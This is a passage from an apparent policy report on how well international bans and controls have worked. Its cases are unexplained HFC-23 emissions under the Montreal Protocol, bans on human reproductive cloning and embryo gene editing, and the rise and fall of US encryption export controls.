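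*Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's panel of technical experts (TEAP), estimates that all known sources together emit 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. Atmospheric measurements imply emissions of about 14,000 tonnes. Between three quarters and nine tenths of the emissions are therefore unexplained, and the uncertainties in the measurements are too small to account for the difference.

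Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) show in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* that the two figures had agreed well for 20 years before 2015. The gap then grew while a few developing countries reported destroying more and more of the gas. Using the station on Jeju, they estimate that eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap. They cannot say where most of the rest comes from, because no station has provided estimates since 2019 for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina, all of which produce the gas.

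This resembles the CFC-11 case, but the evidence of a violation is weaker. Factories reported generating 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and releasing only 1,003. If factories were responsible for the whole gap between reported and total emissions, about half of what they generated would be escaping. Some factories may be failing to destroy what they report destroying, but an unknown source could also be responsible. The gap has persisted for a decade, though total emissions have fallen from a peak of about 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019.

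### The 2026 meeting in Kigali

The members returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. Meg Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, told them that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. They agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, $360 million of it new and $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's experts had estimated that the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The Secretariat still describes the support as adequate.

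The members asked for more scientific analysis on HFC-23 and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially in the global South, but adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade, and will return to the subject in 2027.

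The lack of new stations matters because the existing network is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. The treaty has relied on these measurements to expose false or incomplete reports, and the CFC-11 and HFC-23 cases show how little can be learned from governments' own figures alone.

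### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather strongly affects the hole from year to year, so a single good season is weak evidence of recovery. The trend since the early 2000s is stronger evidence, but the chlorine and bromine already in the atmosphere will take decades to clear. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

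Those dates come from the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The estimate that the world emits 14,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year comes from the new assessment.

The treaty deliberately exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals, and these now threaten the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected only 0.5% of this material to escape and its use to decline. Instead, its use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of it now leaks, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Part of that growth results from the treaty's success, because manufacturers use some of these feedstocks to make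 the HFCs and newer refrigerants that replaced CFCs.

The study projects that, if nothing changes, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 benchmark in 2073. This benchmark differs from the one behind the 2040 date, so the two dates are not comparable. Cutting leaks to the 0.5% that negotiators had assumed would bring recovery forward to 2066, according to the trade publication Refindustry, and eliminating them would gain only one more year. The factories responsible are not breaking any rules, so better enforcement of the treaty would not gain those seven years. Its members would have to extend its limits to feedstocks or require factories to control leaks.

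## Has the ban on cloning people ever been put to the test?

The bans on human reproductive cloning have no confirmed violators, so there is no record of how violators were dealt with, as there is for the Montreal Protocol. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, repeated in September 2026 that there is no scientific evidence of a cloned person. But this is weak evidence that the bans work unless someone who was able to clone a person also wanted to.

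### How nuclear transfer works

To clone an adult animal, scientists take an egg from a female and remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA. They then fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they are cloning, usually with an electric pulse, and prompt it to start dividing as though a sperm had fertilised it. Biologists call this somatic cell nuclear transfer. After about six days, a successful embryo is a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells. The clone's DNA differs slightly from the original animal's because the egg keeps a little of its own DNA outside the nucleus.

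In reproductive cloning, scientists put the embryo into a womb to grow into a baby. In research cloning, they take the embryo apart and grow stem cells from it, which can turn into any kind of tissue. This tissue should match the person who supplied the body cell, so their immune system would be unlikely to reject it. The two procedures are the same until the embryo is about six days old, so a laboratory that learns research cloning also learns how to make an embryo for a pregnancy. People who believe that human life begins at fertilisation object to both, as Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning*.

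Most cloned embryos die because the egg does not fully reset the chemical marks on the body cell's DNA. In a skin cell, these marks switch off the genes the cell doesn't need, and an embryo needs a different pattern. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, compared cloned monkey embryos with embryos made by injecting sperm into eggs. The clones had lost many of the marks that an embryo normally keeps. For some genes, only the father's copy should be active, but in the clones the mother's copy was active too. The placentas of cloned monkeys were overgrown and contained calcium deposits.

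### Which countries ban it?

The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", living or dead (Center for Genetics and Society, *Human Cloning Policies*). The protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so by 2017, according to Langlois. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits reproductive cloning, but applies only when governments are carrying out EU law.

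In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a worldwide treaty on cloning. Every member state accepted a ban on reproductive cloning, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*, but the United States and others also wanted to ban research cloning, and Britain and other countries that allowed it refused. Lorenzi, in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*, reported that 63 national science academies had called for a treaty against reproductive cloning only. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

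The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). It called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, wording that each government could interpret as it liked. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research would continue as before. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, considered a binding convention from 2008 to 2011 but dropped the idea for lack of agreement. Its member states were more favourable in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress by 2017. All these governments supported a ban on cloning people, but it failed because some insisted on combining it with another ban that the rest opposed.

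National laws therefore provide most of the restrictions on cloning people. In *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of 30 countries, Pattinson and Caulfield found that no two had identical rules. Britain passed a separate law against reproductive cloning in 2001, then replaced it in 2008 with a ban in its main fertility act, which also allows research cloning under licence. In the United States, members of both parties introduced bills after Dolly's birth, but Congress enacted none of them, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Some American states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has declared that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission.

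The most recent broad survey is *IFFS Surveillance 2016* (2016), in which the International Federation of Fertility Societies questioned fertility specialists around the world. Its country table lists 55 countries and territories that did not allow reproductive cloning, seven whose position was unknown, and one, Uruguay, that allowed it with restrictions. The survey found no reports of anyone attempting it there.

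The figure of 55 probably overstates the number of legal bans. The respondents were clinicians describing the rules as they understood them, and they counted the United States. Respondents from at least seven of the 55 countries, including Ireland and Malaysia, also said that their country had no regulations on cloning. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* put the number of countries with bans at more than 50 in 2007. The survey also left out most of the world's countries, many of which have never passed a ban. Langlois adds that most national laws specifically mention nuclear transfer, so they may not cover newer ways of making a genetic copy.

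### How often does cloning succeed?

The scientists who made Dolly fused 277 eggs with cells from an adult ewe's udder. Only 29 became embryos good enough to transfer, and one lamb was born. According to Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, scientists had cloned 25 species of mammal by 2024, but only 0.1% to 5% of the eggs they used produced a live animal.

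Primates were harder to clone than sheep. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone monkey embryos, as Greely (2020) recounts in *Human reproductive cloning*. In 2013 the group produced cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them. Adding caffeine to the liquid in which the eggs were kept helped make this possible. Other scientists did the same with cells from adults in 2014. None of these researchers tried to start a pregnancy.

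In January 2018, a group in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned with the Dolly method. The table compares the group's experiments with Dolly. The 2019 figures for embryos, surrogates and pregnancies come from *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, and the 2024 figures from Liao and colleagues.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Live births |
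|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2, both soon died |
| Gene-edited long-tailed macaque, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1, died within a day |
| Rhesus macaque, replacement placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

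In the last experiment, the scientists tried to get around the faulty placenta. They took the cells that would form the body from a cloned embryo and injected them into an embryo made with sperm, in place of its own. The sperm-made embryo then supplied most of the placenta. The resulting monkey was healthy and more than two years old when the group wrote its paper. The apparent great improvement, to one birth from 11 embryos, rests on a single success, so the true rate could be far lower. The group had also started with 113 cloned embryos to get those 11.

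If cloning worked as well in humans as in the more successful long-tailed macaque experiments, one live birth would take about 40 to 65 embryos and 10 to 13 women. Most of the pregnancies would end in miscarriage or stillbirth. Nobody knows the human success rate, and the rhesus results show that success rates can differ sharply even between closely related species.

Clones that survive birth may still be ill. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, described a second cloned ewe in Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky*. It panted constantly because its lungs had not developed properly, and his team put it down within weeks. He asked who would be responsible for a child born like that. Robert Lanza, who worked on early cloned human embryos, told Scientific American that about 25% of cloned animals have obvious problems even when experienced teams make them.

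In October 2026 one of the scientists behind Chile's first cloned horse said that cloning humans would not be complicated and that "the only limitation is ethical" (Castro, 2026, *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse*). That is fair about making the embryo, which several laboratories have done, but the macaque results contradict it for making a healthy baby.

### People who claimed to have cloned a baby

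In the first years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a human. Richard Seed, an American physicist, apparently never acted on his plan. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth.

The Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, set up a company called Clonaid in 1997. It ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, with money from a bereaved father who wanted a copy of his infant son. The FDA stopped the work there, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent scientists to test any of them, saying it had to protect the families' privacy.

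These claims are almost certainly false. Comparing the DNA of a child and the supposed original would have settled the matter in days, and Clonaid had every reason to want the publicity. In those same years, professional cloners with thousands of monkey eggs could not keep cloned embryos alive for a week. Hwang Woo-suk, a mainstream South Korean cloning expert, also made false claims. He reported stem cells from cloned human embryos in *Science* in 2004 and 2005, and by the end of 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent.

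The false claims show that a few people wanted to clone a baby and that somebody was willing to pay, but none of them had the skill to do it. The groups that gained that skill after 2013 were studying stem cells or monkeys.

### Could a cloned child exist without anyone knowing?

A cloned baby would look like any other. Nobody inspects fertility clinics to see where their embryos come from, and only a DNA comparison with the person cloned would reveal a clone. The family would have good reason to keep the secret. So the lack of known births would be weak evidence against a secret one.

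The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a serious attempt. At the success rates seen in macaques, an attempt would require dozens of good human eggs and ten or more surrogate mothers, most of whom would lose their pregnancies. Keeping the surrogates, egg donors and clinic staff quiet would be much harder than hiding one child. If the success rate improved, an attempt would need fewer people, and this obstacle to secrecy would disappear.

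People have also had a realistic chance of breaking the bans on human cloning for only about a decade. Many countries passed these bans in the late 1990s, when nobody knew how to clone a person. Scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013 and have known since 2018 that cloned primates can survive. Enforcement is untested too, since no court is known to have punished anyone for cloning a baby.

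### Danger, low demand, norms or law?

Greely, a law professor at Stanford, called the absence of attempts "a real mystery". He was most surprised that nobody was even announcing plans any more, although the science had improved enormously since Clonaid's day. He did not think people had been persuaded that a clone is just a new person with old genes.

Law is probably not the main reason that no attempts to clone a person are known. Many countries have no ban, yet none are known there either. Laws have also changed little since the early 2000s, when people were announcing plans to clone babies. But most countries with advanced fertility laboratories do have bans or strict regulators, and a scientist who moved abroad to clone a baby would risk a career at home. That risk would deter a professional scientist more than a member of the Raëlian movement.

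Danger explains more of the reluctance to clone people. Langlois found that supporters and opponents of human cloning mostly agree that trying it now would be unethical because of the risks to mother and child. A competent doctor would expect many miscarriages and perhaps a disabled child, along with lawsuits and disgrace. This fits with the lack of interest among the people most able to clone a baby. But danger would not have stopped the mavericks of 2002, when cloning was even riskier. They may have gone quiet simply because journalists stopped believing cloning announcements after Clonaid and Hwang, so the announcements no longer brought free worldwide publicity.

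Demand for cloning people also seems small. Most infertile couples can have a baby by sperm injection or with donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would let someone who produces no eggs or sperm have a genetically related child, but the child would be a copy of that parent and genetically unrelated to the other. Some grieving parents want a lost child back, and a few very rich people might want a copy of themselves. Several companies clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies, though Greely notes that these markets aren't large.

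Scientists also lost their main reason for improving the technique. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary mouse cells back into something like embryonic stem cells, and he and others did it with human cells a year later. Researchers can now make tissue that matches a patient without using eggs or embryos. Just as new refrigerants reduced demand for CFCs, these cells reduced demand for cloned human embryos, so fewer laboratories learned to make them.

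Danger and low demand probably account for most of the restraint, and professional norms reinforce both. Much of the present agreement against cloning people rests on safety, so it may not last. If cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment, the remaining objections would be that a clone might suffer from comparison with the original or lack a sense of being unique. Some members of UNESCO's bioethics committee found that kind of argument unconvincing in 2011.

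### The scientist who edited babies' genes

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Like cloning, it broke a widely shared norm. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but set no criminal penalty.

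He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos despite restrictions on doing so. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene the virus usually needs to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born the following year. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and in one twin they changed only one of the two copies of the gene.

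In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Since 2021, China's criminal code has punished implanting an edited or cloned human embryo with up to seven years in prison.

He Jiankui hid the project from the authorities, who did not discover it themselves. The public learned of it only as he was preparing to announce it. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy and had not reported him publicly. If he had not wanted fame, the children might have gone unnoticed, and a cloned child might too.

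He Jiankui's gene editing had almost no medical benefit, since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. The attraction was being first, which cloning would also offer. One reason he could go ahead is that editing was far easier. He told reporters that his team had used 11 embryos in six attempts before the twin pregnancy, whereas producing two healthy cloned macaques took 79 embryos. A single scientist with ordinary IVF equipment and a few volunteers could therefore break the norm on editing, while a cloner would probably have needed many more women and had many failures to explain.

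### Companies that want to edit embryos

Since 2025 companies have been working openly towards making gene-edited babies, which He Jiankui did in secret. Origin Genomics, a New York startup founded by Cathy Tie, aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million for research on the safety of embryo editing.

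The science is also advancing. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes work at the University of Cambridge with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. British law allows licensed laboratories to do such research for up to 14 days after fertilisation but forbids them to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

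The main obstacle to these companies in the United States is a rule that Congress adopted in 2015, before they were founded, and has renewed in the FDA's annual budget since. It stops the agency from considering any application for a trial with heritably edited embryos. Because no such trial can lawfully begin without the FDA's permission, the rule works as a ban for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In most states, a privately funded company can still edit embryos in the laboratory. In May 2025, three international organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and firms called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

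Rules elsewhere are stricter on paper. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) summarises a survey of 106 countries by Françoise Baylis and colleagues. Of these, 96 had relevant policies and 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None explicitly permitted it. But a company needs only one country that will let it proceed, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates.

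The medical case for editing is narrower than the companies' interest suggests. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have several embryos made by IVF and choose an unaffected one. The fertility societies' 2016 survey found that 57 of 66 countries allowed this screening for single-gene disorders. Editing adds a benefit mainly for the rare couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo. But companies could also sell it as a way to improve healthy children, which gives it a much larger potential market than cloning and gives investors a reason to challenge the rules.

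## Why did the United States give up most of its encryption export controls?

Encrypting a message takes only an ordinary computer and a program that anyone can copy, whereas cloning a person would take dozens of eggs, several surrogate mothers and a specialist laboratory. The US government classed encryption as a munition, which caused it little trouble while the main users were armies, diplomats and banks, but in the 1990s ordinary software began to need encryption.

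### What an extra bit is worth

Encryption depends on a secret number, the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble the message. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works. Engineers measure keys in bits, or binary digits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Searching for a 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work as searching for a 40-bit key.

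The time needed to find a key by trial depends on the machine. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, presented a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second, because its chips were designed only to test keys.

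| Key length | Time to try every key, 1996 computer | Time to try every key, 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | about 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search succeeds about halfway through.

Two computers that have never been in contact also need a way to agree on a key. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Mathematicians know shortcuts for these problems, so the numbers must be much longer than ordinary keys. A 512-bit public key is far weaker than a 128-bit ordinary key, and researchers publicly broke a 512-bit public key in August 1999.

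### Encryption on the munitions list

Until 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Research Council concluded that officials wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, because it made eavesdropping abroad harder for the National Security Agency (NSA). They also wanted to influence what companies built, and any firm that hoped to export had to show its product to the government first.

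Officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong encryption, so banks could get it, but most other customers could not. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to make it much easier to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, provided their public keys had no more than 512 bits. The Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit figure and found none, so it suspected a political compromise.

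The US government had published a stronger cipher, the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. American companies could sell DES freely at home, but about half their sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Many therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a 128-bit version in shops and a 40-bit version for download, and most chose the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, and users who wanted stronger encryption had to replace it themselves.

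### PGP and the man who gave it away

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files. He released it for free in June 1991, someone else posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Volunteers in several countries helped write the next version, which appeared in 1992 and used a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland.

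In 1993 federal investigators began to look into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. It was unclear whether putting a file on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

The rules also worked poorly for printed code. In 1994 officials decided that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a licence. MIT Press then published PGP's human-readable source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

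Customs officers could do little about any of this. A disk that holds encryption software looks like any other, and anyone with one copy abroad can make unlimited more. The same is true of films and of AI model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to encrypt phone calls with 80-bit keys while still allowing police to decrypt them. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Every call would carry data identifying the chip, so investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. This arrangement is known as key escrow.

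The chip's main weakness was that its use was voluntary. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and criminals could choose another product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that the design was flawed. A user could forge the identifying block, because only a 16-bit check with 65,536 possible values protected against forgery, and would then have strong encryption that the police could not open.

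Few people bought the phones, but the government kept pursuing the idea. In 1995 it offered to ease export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if someone held the keys in escrow. In late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys.

### Is computer code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. The following year a federal judge in California, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing system was unconstitutional because officials could take as long as they liked to decide and applicants had no right to challenge a refusal in court.

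An appeals court upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. In September the court withdrew its decision so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision never became settled law. Other courts had disagreed with Patel. Phil Karn, the engineer who had applied to export the textbook and the diskette, lost in Washington in 1996. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, lost in 1998 and won his appeal only in April 2000, after the rules had changed.

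### Breaking keys in public

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read a made-up customer's order that Netscape's browser had protected with 40-bit encryption. He found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power.

The Research Council's committee recommended in 1996 that 56-bit products should be easy to export, because that strength met most general commercial requirements. It thought widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, but wanted the government to relax the controls gradually to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies. But 56-bit keys soon became too weak. Volunteers sharing the work across thousands of computers broke a 56-bit DES key in 1997, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's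 machine broke another in 56 hours in July 1998.

### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, where officials faced deadlines and had to justify refusals. In September 1998 the White House stopped requiring key recovery plans for 56-bit products.

That December the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. American officials presented this as a success, but each member applied the list in its own way. Germany announced in June 1999 that it would not restrict strong encryption and wanted its use to spread. France, which had long had the strictest domestic limits on encryption of any Western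 country, had begun to drop them that January.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999) reported that encryption development outside the United States was continuing and had spread to more countries. It counted 805 products from 35 foreign countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). More than half the members of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill that would have ended most of the controls.

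The White House announced in September 1999 that it would loosen the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any strength to foreign individuals, firms and other non-government customers. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Companies still had to submit each product for one technical review, and they could not export to embargoed countries. Programmers could post published source code online as long as they told the government where it was. In October 2000 the Bureau removed the 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

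### Which pressure came first?

| Pressure | First clear sign | Why it is not the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled programmers in many countries | 1977, when the US government published DES | Few foreign firms built encryption into popular software |
| Commercial demand | 1990, when officials first eased some mass-market exports | Early on, most customers did not ask for strong encryption |
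| Copying at no cost | 1991, with PGP | The government kept its controls for nearly nine more years |
| Public breaking of weak keys | 1995 | It justified allowing longer keys, not abandoning limits |
| Courts | 1996 | Judges disagreed, and the strongest ruling was withdrawn |
| Split allies | 1997, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow | American firms dominated the market anyway |

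By the time the United States lifted most of its controls, the knowledge needed to build strong encryption had been public for more than twenty years, and free programs had been available for almost nine. Neither was enough to end the controls. Anyone determined to encrypt a message could, but the NSA benefited as long as most people didn't bother.

Online shopping changed this because customers began sending card numbers through browsers. American software companies now needed to sell strong encryption to ordinary people abroad, and they were rich enough to get Congress's attention. Public demonstrations of key-breaking helped them by showing that the encryption they were allowed to export was unsafe. In this report's terms, the value of defecting rose because the best permitted alternative had become worthless.

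Yet the big companies, which the controls mainly affected, mostly obeyed them and lobbied for change, because violators could lose their export rights or face prosecution. The controls collapsed because the government repealed them. They had never applied to foreign programmers. Eric Young in Australia began releasing SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web connections, in 1995, and its successor OpenSSL came to run on much of the web. Another Australian program, Fortify, upgraded the export version of Netscape's browser to 128-bit encryption.

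The courts probably mattered most for published source code. The January 2000 rule controlled it especially lightly, which resolved much of the government's dispute with Bernstein shortly before a larger panel of judges was due to hear the case. A free-speech ruling would have helped companies selling finished products much less, and the government had made its earlier concessions to them before any judge ruled.

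The role of foreign competition is less clear. In a study released in January 1996, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. Congress may have been influenced more by the threat that such products would appear than by the products that already existed. By 1999 that threat was more believable because Germany and other allies had made clear that they would not restrain their own companies.

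### Did the controls succeed for a while?

The opposing view is that the controls did what officials wanted for most of a decade. They had not expected to stop foreign encryption altogether, and the intelligence agencies accepted that their access would eventually shrink. In the meantime, most foreign communications stayed unencrypted.

The National Research Council found considerable support for this view. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and foreign firms had not met the demand for stronger encryption than American products offered. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and in the 1990s that was 40-bit encryption or none. Companies also preferred to buy from suppliers with a reputation to protect.

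The number of foreign products was a poor guide to what people could safely use. Critics of the controls relied on a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The company had brochures for more than 800 of them but had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of those. The committee read the brochures for some of the foreign products and found a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one with a master password known to the vendor. It doubted, though, that American products were better on average.

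The main difficulty with the view that export controls delayed the spread of encryption is that encryption was also rare inside the United States, where the law did not restrict it. People may not have wanted it enough. The American comparison is imperfect because weak versions were sold there too, but evidence from after the controls ended points the same way. According to Mozilla, encrypted pages did not exceed half of those loaded in its Firefox browser until early 2017. If export rules had been the main obstacle, use should have risen much faster after 2000. Website certificates also cost money and were a nuisance to install, problems that a free service launched in 2015 did much to fix.

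The controls also did little against the most important targets, because major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which were unbreakable in practice.

The controls probably weakened the encryption in popular products from 1992 to 2000, but they only partly explain why so few people used encryption. They helped the NSA more by making weak encryption the default than by denying strong encryption to anyone. The agency kept trying to weaken encryption after most of the controls ended. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe Bullrun, its secret programme for weakening or getting around commercial encryption.

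### The weak keys that stayed behind

When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on a kind of encryption that both support. In the 1990s, engineers added weak "export" modes so that American servers could connect with foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many servers still accepted them because removing them risked breaking something and leaving them in seemed harmless.

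In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK attack, in which someone controlling the network between a user and a website altered the opening messages so that the server sent a 512-bit export key. A bug made several major browsers accept the key even though they had not requested it. By then anyone could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a quarter of the web's secure servers still supported export keys, including the one that ran the NSA's public website.

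The Logjam attack, announced in May 2015, exploited export modes in a different method of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the web's encryption standard, so even correctly written browsers were exposed. David Adrian and colleagues report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. An attacker could do one long calculation for that number in advance and then break individual connections in about a minute. The researchers could have compromised connections to 7% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites.

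Both attacks required the ability to intercept a victim's network traffic, and browser makers fixed the problem within weeks or months. There is no good evidence that criminals used either on a large scale. But the 512-bit limit that officials set for foreigners in 1992 still left Americans exposed fifteen years after the government dropped it. Anyone who proposes weakening encryption for one group of users has to explain how the weakness will be limited to that group and how engineers will eventually remove it.

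### What remains of the controls

The US government still regulates encryption exports. The international control list it follows covers many products with keys longer than 56 bits, though a broad exception lets companies ship most of them after classifying or reporting them. Sales of some specialised equipment to foreign governments still need a licence, as do most sales to embargoed countries.

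These controls are now mostly paperwork for ordinary consumers and open-source programmers, but officials do enforce them. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a subsidiary of the chipmaker Intel, agreed to pay $750,000 for shipping encryption software without licences to customers that included foreign governments. The company had reported the shipments itself.

The alternatives to American products have also multiplied. The 2016 *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, by Schneier and his co-authors, counted 865 encryption products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. If a country had weakened its own companies' products, people there would have had plenty of others to choose from.

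### Britain's order to Apple

Governments that want access to encrypted data now concentrate on the few companies whose products most people use. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot hand over the contents even when a court orders it to.

The British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. The government refused to confirm that the order existed, but judges confirmed it on 19 November 2026 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The government had not shown that confirming it would damage national security.

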